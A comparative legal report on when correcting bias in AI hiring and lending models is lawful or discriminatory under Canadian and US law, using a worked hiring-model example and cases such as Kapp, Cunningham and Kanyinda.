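# When correcting bias in AI outputs is permitted and when it is discrimination: Canadian and US law compared

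## How can correcting a biased model be discrimination?

Employers, lenders and public agencies use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, lend to or investigate. Some of these models disadvantage groups that discrimination law protects. Kim (2022) gives examples in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a study of US law on the subject. One recruitment model marked down women who applied for programming jobs because most of the people in its training data were men. A health-care tool directed more resources to white patients than to Black patients with the same level of need.

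Developers can try to fix such a model with a corrective intervention, a deliberate change to the model or its outputs meant to reduce a disadvantage that falls on a group. But they can seldom do this without knowing who belongs to which group, and the law restricts what they may do with that knowledge. The law forbids discrimination on protected grounds, such as race, sex and disability, and a developer's good intentions don't automatically remove that protection. People who do worse after a correction may therefore have a discrimination complaint of their own. Kim asks, for example, whether model-builders who take race into account to prevent bias against Black people have discriminated against white people.

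### A hiring model with a gap

Suppose a company uses a model to score 1,000 job applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off. It interviews 240 people from A and 30 from B. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, so A's rate is 30% and B's is 15%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough line below which a gap looks substantial, although *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) notes that the regulator itself called this "merely a rule of thumb".

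The figures don't show why the gap exists. The company's records may contain errors about B's members, or past managers may have rated them unfairly. Or the scores may accurately reflect a difference in experience caused by discrimination elsewhere.

Now suppose the company wants equal selection rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity, and still has 270 interviews to give. It must interview 27% of each group, which means 216 people from A and 54 from B. That is 24 fewer from A and 24 more from B than in the original outcome. If the scores stay the same, the company needs a different cut-off for each group. Say the original cut-off was 70 points and the new ones are 72 for A and 64 for B. An applicant from A with 71 points now misses out while an applicant from B with 65 gets an interview, solely because of their group membership.

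*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) concludes that eliminating both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes is generally impossible. This follows from arithmetic when the scores are fixed and run higher in one group. It is less obvious when the company is free to rebuild the model and so change the scores, and much of the legal argument is about what that freedom allows.

### Why removing the protected ground fails

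Deleting group membership from the data, an obvious remedy, can leave the selection rates unchanged. Suppose the model receives applicants' postal codes but not their group. Of A's 800 applicants, 640 live in the west of the city and 160 in the east. Of B's 200, 40 live in the west and 160 in the east. The model advances 35% of applicants from the west and 10% from the east, regardless of group. It therefore advances 224 + 16 = 240 people from A and 14 + 16 = 30 from B, so the selection rates are still 30% and 15%.

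The postal code here is a proxy, a neutral feature that carries information about a protected ground. The company could delete it too, but other proxies would probably remain. Kim reports that computer scientists disagree about how to define fairness but agree that withholding race or sex from a model won't prevent biased results. Some proxies are hard to spot, and features that look harmless on their own can act as a proxy in combination. Others are relevant to the job as well as correlated with the protected group, so a developer who removes all proxies may have little left to predict with.

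If the company deletes its group data, it also can't calculate the two selection rates, so nobody there finds out about the 0.5. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, reports that every method it surveys for correcting bias also needs access to the protected attribute.

Holding the data is legally safer than acting on it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) distinguishes classifying people to investigate a system from classifying them to distribute benefits and burdens, and argues that US courts have not treated the first as equivalent to the discrimination it is meant to detect. New York City even requires employers to obtain a bias audit of automated hiring tools each year before using them.

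Many US firms are nonetheless wary of even knowing people's race and sex. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test their credit models. Lenders commonly separate the staff who build a model from the staff who test it for bias, and give only the testers race and sex data. These data are often estimated from surnames and addresses because lenders hesitate to ask customers. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model after a bad test result but weren't allowed to see the result, so they didn't know what to change. Another lender gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but capped the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic data.

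When these lenders find a gap, they look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another policy or model that serves the same legitimate need with a smaller disparity. Most of the people interviewed described a crude search in which the lender removes one input feature, retrains the model, checks the result, and repeats. Black and colleagues note that methods that use demographic data more directly are generally more effective, but that lenders avoid them for fear of a discrimination claim. The interviews are evidence of what practitioners believe about the law, and a court might well disagree, but the belief alone is enough to leave disparities in place.

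### Where a correction can enter

A developer who does use group information can use it at several points. The first is the data. The company might gather more records of successful employees from B, or discard supervisors' ratings that marked B's members down for the same output. The next is the choice of target, the measurable quantity that stands in for what the company wants to predict. The health-care tool's designers erred here by using medical spending as a stand-in for illness, because Black patients consumed less care at the same level of need. Kim recounts that researchers who switched the target to chronic conditions got a model that predicted about as well and had a much smaller racial gap.

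The training objective is the formula that training tries to minimise, usually some measure of prediction error. A developer can add a fairness constraint or penalty, for example

error + λ × |selection rate of A − selection rate of B|,

where a larger λ presses harder for equal rates, often at some cost in accuracy. Training then needs everyone's group, but the finished model can run without it.

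Developers have other ways to intervene in language models, which can read a résumé and write an assessment of it. They can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and carry the same grade. They can also put instructions in front of every résumé, such as an instruction to disregard names. A third method, activation steering, changes the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A developer measures how those numbers shift when a name typical of A replaces one typical of B, then subtracts that shift while the model is running. In this report, "steering" means both instructions and activation steering, which change outputs without retraining.

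Finally, the company can leave the model unchanged and either add points to B's final scores or use separate cut-offs, like the 72 and 64 above.

Much of the legal debate concerns whether a correction happens at training time, when developers build the model, or at prediction time, when the finished model scores or answers about a new person. Separate cut-offs for each group require knowing an applicant's group at prediction time, whereas better data or a new target does not. An instruction to disregard names is harder to classify because it applies at prediction time but doesn't require anyone to know the applicant's group. US law does not treat all these methods alike.

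### What the law calls discrimination

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected ground, and disparate impact means unjustified harm to a group from a neutral rule. The Canadian terms are direct discrimination and adverse-effect discrimination. In the hiring example, an applicant from B who challenges the original model would allege disparate impact, while the applicant from A with 71 points would allege disparate treatment.

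A gap of 30% to 15% doesn't settle a US case, because a disparate impact must also be unjustified. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In Canada, a neutral rule recently failed when Quebec excluded all refugee claimants, men and women alike, from subsidised childcare. In *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* (2026), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the exclusion discriminated against women, who more often have the main responsibility for children and need childcare in order to work.

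*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) observes that machine-learning papers often equate disparate treatment with giving a model the protected attribute as an input. It calls that reading "highly contestable" because the legal question is whether a person acted with discriminatory intent. A developer may include race as an input with no wish to harm anyone, or may choose race-free inputs in order to change who gets hired.

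Kim thinks scholars have too often assumed that correcting a biased model is discrimination and gone straight to asking whether some exception excuses it. In Kim's view, many race-aware changes make a procedure fairer without deciding anything about an individual because of race. Kim also argues that a prediction problem has no single correct model. Several models can perform equally well and still disagree about particular people, and even a different random draw of training data can change who gets through. An applicant from A therefore can't easily show that a debiased model took away an interview that was rightfully theirs. This argument is persuasive for changes to data or target, but much weaker for separate cut-offs on existing scores, where the company can list exactly who lost an interview and why. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) takes a similar position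 to Kim's, citing the legal scholar Deborah Hellman for the view that using race to choose a model's other factors isn't necessarily disparate treatment.

The US executive branch now takes nearly the opposite position. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on law, maintains that even race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. The victims are the members of the group who are "balanced down". On this view, if A and B are racial groups, a company that picks a new target so that more of B will advance has discriminated against A, even though no score used anyone's race. The opinion is not a court ruling. Kim looks for a decision about a person that was based on race, while the Office of Legal Counsel looks at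 why the company changed the procedure.

Two older ideas about the point of equality law lie underneath. Chien and colleagues describe them as anticlassification, which forbids sorting people by protected grounds whatever the aim, and antisubordination, which forbids practices that keep disadvantaged groups down and may require attention to group membership. Someone who holds the first view can condemn the 72 and 64 cut-offs without asking who A and B are. Someone who holds the second has to ask, because the same cut-offs could help a group with a history of exclusion or add to the advantages of a group that never had one. (In what follows, B is the disadvantaged group.)

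Canadian courts apply substantive equality, which is closer to the second view. Mason explains in *Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms*, a Library of Parliament paper, that identical treatment is not enough and that a law's effect on different groups matters. Equality may therefore sometimes call for different treatment.

### Who has to obey which law

In both countries the constitution binds governments, and ordinary statutes bind private employers, lenders and service providers. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, does not apply to private corporations as such. But a private body that carries out a specific government program must generally comply with the Charter in that work, according to *Section 32(1)*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the Charter's reach. This could include a contractor that screens applicants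 for a public benefit.

Otherwise, a private company in Canada answers to human rights legislation, and which statute applies depends on its business. The Government of Canada lists chartered banks, airlines, broadcasters and interprovincial telephone companies as federally regulated, while shops and restaurants fall under provincial or territorial law. The federal *Canadian Human Rights Act* (Department of Justice Canada) forbids refusing to employ someone "directly or indirectly" on a prohibited ground. It also covers hiring policies that tend to deprive a class of people of opportunities, which fairly describes what the screening model does to B if the gap rests on a prohibited ground.

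US federal anti-discrimination law has separate statutes for different activities. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing. These statutes do not always cover the firm that built the model. Black and colleagues note that fair-lending law applies to institutions that give consumers credit, but not to vendors of credit scores.

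The constitutions also differ in what they forbid. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), the US Equal Protection Clause and all civil rights statutes prohibit disparate treatment, but only some of the statutes address disparate impact, and the Clause does not. The Charter covers both, and *Section 15*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the Charter's equality guarantee, confirms that a claimant does not have to prove intent.

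Suppose a city government, rather than a company, runs the hiring model, and A and B are racial groups. In the United States, the original gap violates the Constitution only if somebody intended it. But the separate cut-offs are a racial classification because they use race to decide how individuals are treated. Courts would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. In Canada, the original gap could itself breach the Charter, and the city could defend the correction as an ameliorative program, which aims to improve the conditions of a disadvantaged group. Human rights statutes have a similar category, the special program, which private bodies can also use.

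Comparing Canada and the United States is instructive because much of the context for this difference is similar. Both regulate private firms mainly through statute, both recognise that neutral rules can discriminate, and a vendor can sell the same screening model in Toronto and New York. But the Charter expressly allows ameliorative programs, in a subsection to which the Supreme Court of Canada gave independent force in *R. v. Kapp* (2008). The US Constitution has no such clause, and in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) the US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. The countries are also diverging on whether employers should collect group data. According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission, Canada's Employment Equity Act generally requires federally regulated employers with more than 100 employees to collect data and plan for equity for women, Aboriginal peoples, visible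 minorities and people with disabilities. In July 2026, by contrast, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposed to abolish its workforce reports (EEOC, 2026), including one that, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), dates from 1966 and now covers private employers with at least 100 employees.

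## How does the Canadian Charter protect ameliorative programs?

Section 15(1) of the Charter makes every individual equal "before and under the law" and guarantees everyone the law's equal protection and benefit without discrimination. It lists race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, and mental or physical disability, and courts can recognise similar characteristics, called analogous grounds. Under section 15(2), this guarantee does not prevent laws, programs or activities whose "object" is to improve the situation of disadvantaged people or groups.

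Section 15(2) of the Charter was written partly in response to American challenges to affirmative action programs as "reverse discrimination". The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Alberta (Aboriginal Affairs and Northern Development) v. Cunningham* (2011) that the subsection exists to save Canadian programs from that charge. The Court reasoned that a program that helps one group unavoidably leaves others out, and that a government that had to help every disadvantaged group equally might be unable to target help at any of them.

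Suppose again that a city runs the hiring model from the previous section, with cut-offs of 72 for group A and 64 for group B, and that A and B are racial groups. The applicant from A who missed an interview with 71 points would sue under section 15(1), and the city would defend itself under section 15(2).

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant under section 15(1) must show that a law or government action creates a distinction on a protected ground, either on its face or in its impact. The claimant must also show that the law or action imposes a burden or denies a benefit with the effect of "reinforcing, perpetuating, or exacerbating disadvantage". If the claimant proves both, the government can still justify the law or action under section 1 of the Charter, which allows reasonable limits on rights. The government must show that its objective is important, that its means are rationally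 connected to that objective and impair the right as little as reasonably possible, and that the benefits outweigh the harm.

Claimants used to face a harder test. The Library of Parliament (2013) reports that, from 1999, they had to identify a "comparator group" of people in similar circumstances and show that the disadvantage impaired human dignity. The Supreme Court moved away from both requirements in 2008, acknowledging that parts of the test had become a barrier for disadvantaged groups.

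The distinction can arise from a rule's effects, even if it does not appear in the wording. Joanne Fraser and two other retired members of the RCMP, Canada's federal police, had shared jobs because they were struggling to combine full-time work with childcare. Members who took unpaid leave or were suspended could buy full pension credit for the time they had not worked, but job-sharers could not. The pension rules did not mention sex, but most job-sharers were women with children. In *Fraser v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020), the Supreme Court held by six to three that the rules had a disproportionate impact on women and perpetuated their historical disadvantage.

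The majority in *Fraser* found two kinds of evidence especially helpful: evidence about the barriers a group faces and evidence about the results a rule produces in practice. Ideally a claimant brings both, but neither is mandatory. Clear and consistent statistical disparities can be enough even if nobody knows exactly what causes them, which helps someone challenging a model whose builders can't explain why one group scores lower.

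Two years later, in *R. v. Sharma* (2022), a narrower majority was stricter about causation. Cheyenne Sharma, a woman of Ojibwa ancestry, was 20 and facing eviction with a small child when she carried nearly two kilograms of cocaine into Canada for a promised $20,000. In 2012, Parliament had amended the Criminal Code to make people convicted of her offence ineligible for conditional sentences, which offenders serve in the community instead of in jail. She argued that the amendments discriminated against Indigenous offenders. The five judges in the majority accepted that Indigenous incarceration was a crisis but rejected her claim because she had no statistics showing that the amendments had created or contributed to higher imprisonment of Indigenous offenders relative to others. There must be a causal link, but a court may infer it, and the challenged law need not be the only or main cause.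 The four dissenters thought the amendments discriminated because they weakened another provision, which requires judges to give particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders.

Applicants from B who challenge the city's uncorrected model would be in a better position than Sharma was, because the model's records provide the comparison she lacked, between interview rates of 30% for A and 15% for B. But the *Sharma* majority held that governments have no general duty to remedy social inequality, and that they may address it step by step when they legislate. The city therefore doesn't have to correct an inequality that its model plays no part in.

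### A 24-hour fishery

Until *R. v. Kapp* (2008), section 15(2) had little independent force. Sophia Moreau explains in *R. v. Kapp: New Directions for Section 15* that courts treated it largely as an aid to interpreting section 15(1), so a program's ameliorative purpose was one factor weighing against a finding of discrimination.

The case arose from a strategy the federal government introduced in 1992 to involve Aboriginal people in commercial fishing. As part of a pilot program, the government issued a communal licence to three bands, or First Nations communities, in British Columbia. The licence gave them the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours and to sell their catch. Most of the commercial fishers it excluded were non-Aboriginal, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Supreme Court Approves Affirmative Action Program* (2008).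 Some of them fished anyway in protest. According to BCCLA's *R v Kapp Case Summary for Charter Activity* (2023), the authorities charged them with fishing at a prohibited time, and they responded that the licence discriminated against them on the basis of race.

The fishers lost, although the licence did distinguish by race. The Court held that a program does not violate section 15 if the government can show that its purpose is to improve or remedy a group's situation, and that the group is disadvantaged and defined by a listed or analogous ground. York University's *Equality Rights versus Aboriginal Reconciliation* (2008) sets out this test and how the Court applied it to the fishery. The Centre for Constitutional Studies reports that the program passed because its aims included financial self-sufficiency for Aboriginal communities and negotiated solutions to their fishing claims, and because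 the bands were disadvantaged in income, education and other respects.

Once a claimant shows a distinction on a protected ground, a government that relies on section 15(2) can make its case before the court considers whether the distinction perpetuates disadvantage. If the defence succeeds, the claim ends. If it fails, the court returns to section 15(1), and the claimant must still prove that the distinction perpetuates disadvantage. A correction that falls outside section 15(2) is therefore not automatically unlawful. The city could still dispute the disadvantage and, if that failed, defend the correction under section 1.

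### Purpose before results

Under *Kapp*, a government doesn't have to prove that its program works. The wording of section 15(2) supports this, since it covers programs that have amelioration as their "object". The fishery in *Kapp* was also a pilot program. Requiring proof of success in advance would make it hard for governments to try anything new, because a new program has no results to show if someone challenges it at the start.

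The Alberta Court of Appeal made roughly this demand in the litigation that led to *Cunningham*. It struck down an exclusion from an ameliorative program partly because it saw no evidence that the exclusion would further the program's goals. The Supreme Court called this an error because the government need only show that it was rational to conclude that its chosen means would contribute to the program's purpose.

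Courts must still examine the evidence to decide whether a program's stated purpose is genuine, because a "naked declaration" of good purpose is not enough. The program must also correlate with a disadvantage that the target group actually suffers. Programs that use irrational means are not protected.

None of these cases concerned a statistical model, but the test applies fairly easily to the city's cut-offs. The city would need to say that it adopted them to improve B's position, show that B is disadvantaged, and connect the cut-offs to that disadvantage. The impact ratio of 0.5 would help, as would evidence about why B's members score lower, such as biased ratings by past managers. The city would not have to prove that the people it interviewed from B later did well, but if it learned after several years that none of them had been hired, it would find it harder to defend the policy as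 rational.

A fairness constraint that a developer switches on by default is harder to defend under section 15(2), which protects help for the disadvantaged. The penalty from the previous section, λ × |selection rate of A − selection rate of B|, uses the absolute difference, so it applies equally whichever group is behind. If B, the disadvantaged group, did better in one hiring round, the penalty would shift interviews from B to A. Because the formula doesn't account for which group is disadvantaged, it doesn't obviously have the object that section 15(2) requires. A city that wanted the protection would do better to decide which group it was helping, write down why, and apply the penalty only when that group is behind.

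### Who may a program leave out?

The fishers in *Kapp* challenged a program that served a disadvantaged group and excluded them. The claimants in *Cunningham* were also excluded from the program they challenged, but they were Aboriginal and had belonged to the community it served.

The Métis are descendants of European men and Indian women (the term used in the case and the statutes) who developed a distinct culture on the Canadian plains. Governments made treaties with Indian bands and set aside reserves for them, but gave Métis communities no land base. Alberta negotiated with its Métis in the 1980s and in 1990 granted title to the land of eight settlements, under a statute meant to preserve Métis culture and self-government. With some exceptions, the statute barred anyone registered under the federal Indian Act from settlement membership. Members who voluntarily registered lost their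 membership.

Several members of the Cunningham family, who belonged to the Peavine settlement, registered to get medical benefits. The province's registrar removed them from the membership list in 2001. They could apparently keep living in the settlement, but without a vote or a say in how it was run. They argued that people can be both Métis and Indian and that the law should respect this.

All nine judges ruled against them. In *Kapp*, the Court had limited section 15(2) to distinctions that "serve and are necessary to" the ameliorative purpose. It now explained that "necessary" did not mean essential. The distinction must in a real sense serve or advance the program's object and go no further than the object justifies. The Court thought the exclusion met this standard. The Métis had long defined themselves as a people distinct from Indians, and members who already had hunting rights,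 housing and medical benefits under the Indian Act might have less interest in winning similar benefits for the Métis. The rule had also come out of long consultation with the Métis.

Much depended on how the Court described the program's object. The claimants said it was to benefit Alberta's Métis in general, which makes excluding people who had lived as Métis for most of their lives seem perverse. The Court said it was to secure a land base for a Métis identity distinct from surrounding Indian cultures, which comes close to implying the exclusion. The Court warned that defining an object too broadly or too narrowly would skew the analysis, but it offered no formula for getting the definition right.

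The Court had reached a similar result in *Lovelace v. Ontario* (2000). Ontario had allowed a casino on a reserve for the benefit of registered Indian bands. Off-reserve Aboriginal communities that were no better off challenged their exclusion and lost. A government may apparently choose between two groups with similar histories of disadvantage, provided that the choice is related to the program's purpose.

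### When the people a program is meant to help complain

Quebec tried to apply section 15(2) more broadly. Its Pay Equity Act of 1996 required employers to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women until it matched the pay for men's jobs of equal value. Ten years later, only 47% of employers had drawn up the required plan. Quebec eased the obligation in 2009, hoping more employers would comply. Employers now had to audit their pay every five years. If an audit found that women's pay had fallen behind since the last one, the employer generally had to correct it only from then on, and did not have to disclose when the gap had opened.

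*Equality Rights and Pay Equity* (Koshan and Watson Hamilton, 2018) records that unions challenged these amendments and that the government invoked sections 15(2) and 1 in defence. In *Quebec (A.G.) v. APTS* (2018), usually called *Alliance*, a majority of six rejected the section 15(2) defence in three short paragraphs. Justice Abella wrote that the subsection protects a program from challenges by people it was never intended to benefit, but does not stop the people a law is supposed to help from suing under section 15(1). The majority found that the amendments amounted to an amnesty for discrimination that occurred between audits. It also rejected the section 1 defence because Quebec had virtually no evidence that stricter enforcement would have failed.

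In *Alliance*, the unions argued that Quebec could never weaken a continuous duty it had once imposed on employers. The majority disagreed and judged the new provisions by their own effects. By the same reasoning, a city that replaced one correction with a milder one wouldn't breach the Charter merely by weakening it, but it would have to defend the new version's effects on B.

A companion case, *Centrale des syndicats du Québec* (2018), concerned women in workplaces such as those with no men's jobs for comparison. LEAF, a women's legal organisation that intervened in the case, notes that the 1996 Act had no method for calculating adjustments in these workplaces, so the women had to wait for one. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, some judges saw no sex discrimination because they thought the distinction rested on the unusual workplaces and the law had benefited the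 women by correcting low pay. Justice Abella found a breach but considered it justified, while Chief Justice McLachlin found an unjustified breach. The Court upheld the law, but only after the ordinary analysis under section 15(1) and section 1, which section 15(2) did not allow the province to avoid.

The majority in *Fraser* also held that an ameliorative purpose is not enough to shield legislation from section 15(1). This is consistent with *Kapp*, where such a purpose did defeat the claim, because the claimants were in different positions. The fishers in *Kapp* were outsiders to a program for other people, whereas the RCMP officers in *Fraser* were using a job-sharing scheme of the kind that mothers of young children needed. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020), Justices Brown and Rowe, in dissent, described job-sharing as an attempt to accommodate employees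 with children and thought that its failure to remove every disadvantage didn't make it discriminatory.

### Kanyinda and incomplete programs

The dissenters' concern arose again in a 2026 case. Bijou Cibuabua Kanyinda arrived in Quebec in October 2018 with three young children and claimed refugee protection. While she waited for a decision, which came in January 2021, she obtained a work permit and looked for subsidised daycare. The province refused because its regulation did not include refugee claimants among the categories of parents who qualified.

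Eight of the nine judges in *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* held that this exclusion breached the Charter, but they followed three different lines of reasoning. The majority of six, led by Justice Karakatsanis, relied on sex as the ground of discrimination, because women do more of the childcare. It took an "intersectional" approach, meaning that it considered the combined effect of being a woman and a refugee claimant, and it held that a disproportionate effect on a subgroup of women was enough. The province said it wanted to reserve the subsidy for people with a sufficient connection to Quebec. But it already subsidised several other groups without permanent status, and the majority saw no rational connection between that aim and the exclusion. As a remedy, the majority read refugee claimants into the regulation, with or without a work permit.

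Justice Rowe agreed that there was sex discrimination but objected to using intersecting disadvantages to establish the initial distinction, because he feared courts would use them to add new protected grounds indirectly. He thought the exclusion was rational and found it unjustified only because the harm to these women clearly outweighed the speculative and marginal benefits. Chief Justice Wagner would have directly recognised refugee claimant status as an analogous ground.

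Justice Côté dissented alone. She found that the evidence did not properly compare men and women refugee claimants, and pointed out that a tax credit made unsubsidised places nearly as affordable. In her view, the regulation left an existing inequality in place but did not make it worse. She also feared that requiring governments to provide every benefit without discriminatory gaps might discourage them from trying to reduce inequality at all.

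The judgment's official headnote, which summarises all four opinions, does not mention section 15(2). It describes an argument about section 15(1) and section 1, and includes the majority's statement that the daycare scheme's ameliorative character "does not make it immune from s. 15(1) scrutiny". That statement is broadly consistent with *Alliance*. One purpose of subsidised daycare was to help mothers who, like Kanyinda, wanted to work.

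The fit is less obvious on the Chief Justice's approach. If the discrimination was against refugee claimants as such, Quebec could have tried to argue that they were outside a program for women, much as the Cunninghams were outside the settlements. But it would have had to explain how turning away refugee claimants advances the goal of getting mothers into work. A concern about ties to the province explains why Quebec might want to save money on newcomers, which is a different goal.

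The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Supreme Court of Canada Rules that Excluding Refugee Claimants from Subsidized Childcare* notes that the majority gave little room to arguments about incremental reform in deciding whether there was a breach. The majority said that governments may still act incrementally. But after *Kanyinda*, a government that has left out part of a protected group should expect to defend the omission with evidence, probably under section 1.

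This could matter for a correction that uses broad categories. Suppose B's 200 applicants are 120 men and 80 women, and the city's new cut-off gives interviews to 45 of the men and 9 of the women. The total is 54, or 27%, the same rate as for A, so the model satisfies demographic parity by race. But the rate is 37.5% for B's men and about 11% for its women. The city couldn't use section 15(2) to block a claim by those women, because they belong to the group it set out to help. They would still need to link the gap to the model, as *Sharma* requires, and the city could try to justify the result. An audit that reported only the two racial rates would not show this gap.

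### Does the test defer too much?

Critics of *Kapp*, including Moreau, have objected that its test defers too much to governments and allows them to exclude other disadvantaged groups. If a plausible good purpose and a rational plan are enough, a government can help one disadvantaged group and exclude another without answering under section 15(1) for the effects on those it excludes. Denise Réaume's *Defending Human Rights Codes from the Charter* (2012), which the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *R. v. Kapp* lists among the commentary on the case, addresses the related concern that Charter tests might spread into the human rights codes that bind private bodies.

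The objection is stronger than the facts of *Kapp* suggest. Commercial fishers with no history of exclusion would probably have lost even without section 15(2), because they would have struggled to show that one closed day on the river perpetuated a disadvantage. The same is true of most members of A. The subsection is most likely to change the outcome for claimants who could have proved disadvantage, such as the Cunninghams or the off-reserve communities in *Lovelace*.

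*Cunningham* gives the critics some support. The Court of Appeal had looked for evidence that registered Indians were overrunning the settlements and found none. The Supreme Court found it enough that extending membership to significant numbers of them "may undercut" the program's goals. The Peavine council had also sent the registrar only the names of the Cunningham family, although other members had obtained Indian status too. The family alleged bad faith, but nobody had brought a separate legal challenge on that point, so the Court did not consider it. A program with an admirable object can still treat particular people badly, and a court examining the object may miss this.

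In *Cunningham*, however, the Court stressed how unusual the program was. It concerned the identity of the Métis, whom the Constitution recognises as a separate people, and part of that identity was being neither Indian nor Inuit. A city's hiring policy has no comparable feature, so a judge would have good reason to examine its exclusions more closely. The Court also called its standard a tentative answer that later cases might refine. *Alliance* then allowed a program's intended beneficiaries to bring their own claim, and *Kanyinda* extended this to a subgroup. These two decisions answer the critics when the excluded people belong to the group the program is meant to help, but *Cunningham* remains an obstacle for claimants from a different disadvantaged group.

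Correcting a hiring model can easily harm members of another historically excluded group. Suppose 100 of A's 800 applicants belong to a smaller racial group, C, with its own history of exclusion, and the city counts them as part of A because its software compares only two groups. Raising A's cut-off from 70 to 72 then raises it for C as well. The city might reply that it has only 270 interviews, so extra places for B must be taken from other applicants. That is a rational explanation, and under a very deferential reading of *Kapp* it might be enough. But the city could have taken those places from the rest of A and helped B just as much. A court that took seriously the words about going no further than the object justifies could refuse section 15(2) protection for that part of the policy. It would then return to section 15(1), where C's members, unlike most of A, would have a disadvantage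 to point to.

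## What may private organisations in Canada do, and what did the AI bill propose?

If a private company rather than a city sets the cut-offs of 72 and 64, it can't rely on section 15(2), because the Charter doesn't bind it. The applicant from A who scored 71 and missed an interview would complain under a human rights statute, and the company would defend its policy as a special program. The statute would be the Canadian Human Rights Act for a bank and Ontario's Human Rights Code for a shop in Toronto.

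### Who may run a special program?

Section 16 of the federal Act allows any "person", including private employers and service providers, to adopt or carry out a special program. According to the Department of Justice Canada's text, the program must be "designed to" prevent, eliminate or reduce a group's disadvantages related to a prohibited ground. It must do this by improving the group's opportunities in employment, accommodation, goods, services or facilities. The section also covers disadvantages that a group is likely to suffer but hasn't yet, so a company that finds the impact ratio of 0.5 during testing can correct the model before it has rejected anyone.

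The Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Levelling the field*, a guide for federally regulated organisations, says a special program can be any plan, arrangement, rule or policy. A separate cut-off is a rule, so it seems to qualify. The organisation must be able to show that it designed the program to benefit the target group, with a "genuine intent" to deal with an identified disadvantage. The program can't push anyone out of their current job. It may exclude other disadvantaged groups if the exclusion advances its objective. This last condition could help group C from the previous section, because B's extra interviews didn't depend on raising C's cut-off.

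A bank might instead include the cut-offs in its plan under the Employment Equity Act, where the conditions are stricter. The Commission says "special measures" in such a plan must be temporary and proportional to the under-representation, and that employers must develop them with employee representatives. A cut-off that stays in the model after the under-representation has ended would not meet those conditions.

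Under section 14 of Ontario's Human Rights Code, which appears in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Special programs*, a program qualifies if it is designed to relieve hardship or economic disadvantage, is designed to help disadvantaged people or groups achieve equal opportunity, or is "likely to contribute" to eliminating violations of rights under the Code. The first two grounds depend on the program's purpose, and the third on its likely effect. Lower cut-offs for B fit most naturally under the second.

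Neither statute requires advance approval. The federal commission can give advice on request. Ontario's commission can designate a program as special for up to five years, and the designation counts as proof in a legal proceeding unless someone produces contrary evidence. A refusal counts as proof against the program in the same way, so applying carries some risk. The Ontario commission has generally declined to designate programs, according to *Legislative framework governing the operation of ameliorative programs*, a survey of the Canadian rules.

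Other provinces have different rules. The Alberta Civil Liberties Research Centre (2018) reported that British Columbia required its commission's approval for programs outside employment. For employment programs, a consideration under the province's code was whether the program was reasonably likely to achieve its objective. A company that uses one hiring model across Canada can't assume that satisfying Ontario's test is enough.

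### What the company has to show

The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Your guide to special programs and the Human Rights Code* (2010) advises organisations to write down whom a program will benefit, why those people are disadvantaged, how the program should help and how long it should last. The evidence should be objective, such as census figures, rather than personal impressions. In one case the guide cites, Ontario's Human Rights Tribunal considered a teachers' federation's women-only programs and executive posts, and relied on the federation's statistics about how few women held leadership positions.

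*Horne v. Public Service Alliance of Canada*, which Mondaq summarises, is closer to the hiring example. The Alliance, a union, advertised for a grievance officer and said the successful candidate would be "a qualified woman". A male lawyer applied, didn't get an interview, and complained of sex discrimination. He argued that nothing about the job justified hiring only women. The union produced an equity plan and a task force report on women's under-representation, and he did not challenge this evidence. The Tribunal accepted the plan as a special program and dismissed his complaint.

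Cut-offs that still give A 216 of the 270 interviews look modest if an Ontario employer may exclude men from a job. But the union's equity committee had analysed its workforce before recommending that a woman fill this particular job. A company that buys a model with the vendor's cut-offs already set may have no such analysis to show the Tribunal. A future complainant might also contest the evidence, which the lawyer in *Horne* did not do.

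Some corrections probably don't need section 14. The Ontario guide says that an organisation that finds systemic discrimination in its practices must change them, and it distinguishes special programs from steps the law already requires. Its example of a required step is a separate bus service for people with disabilities who can't use ordinary transit, which it treats as part of the duty to accommodate them. Suppose B's scores are low because past managers rated its members lower for the same work. A company that discards those ratings is arguably just ending its own discrimination. Applying separate cut-offs to accurate scores is much more clearly a special program, because it gives B extra help.

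### Roberts and exclusions within a program

Edwin Roberts was 71 and legally blind when he applied in 1986 for help buying a vision aid. Ontario's Assistive Devices Program turned him down because of his age. According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission, it provided the magnifiers he wanted only to people under 25. A board of inquiry and then the Divisional Court held that the whole program was a special program, so its age limit could not be discriminatory.

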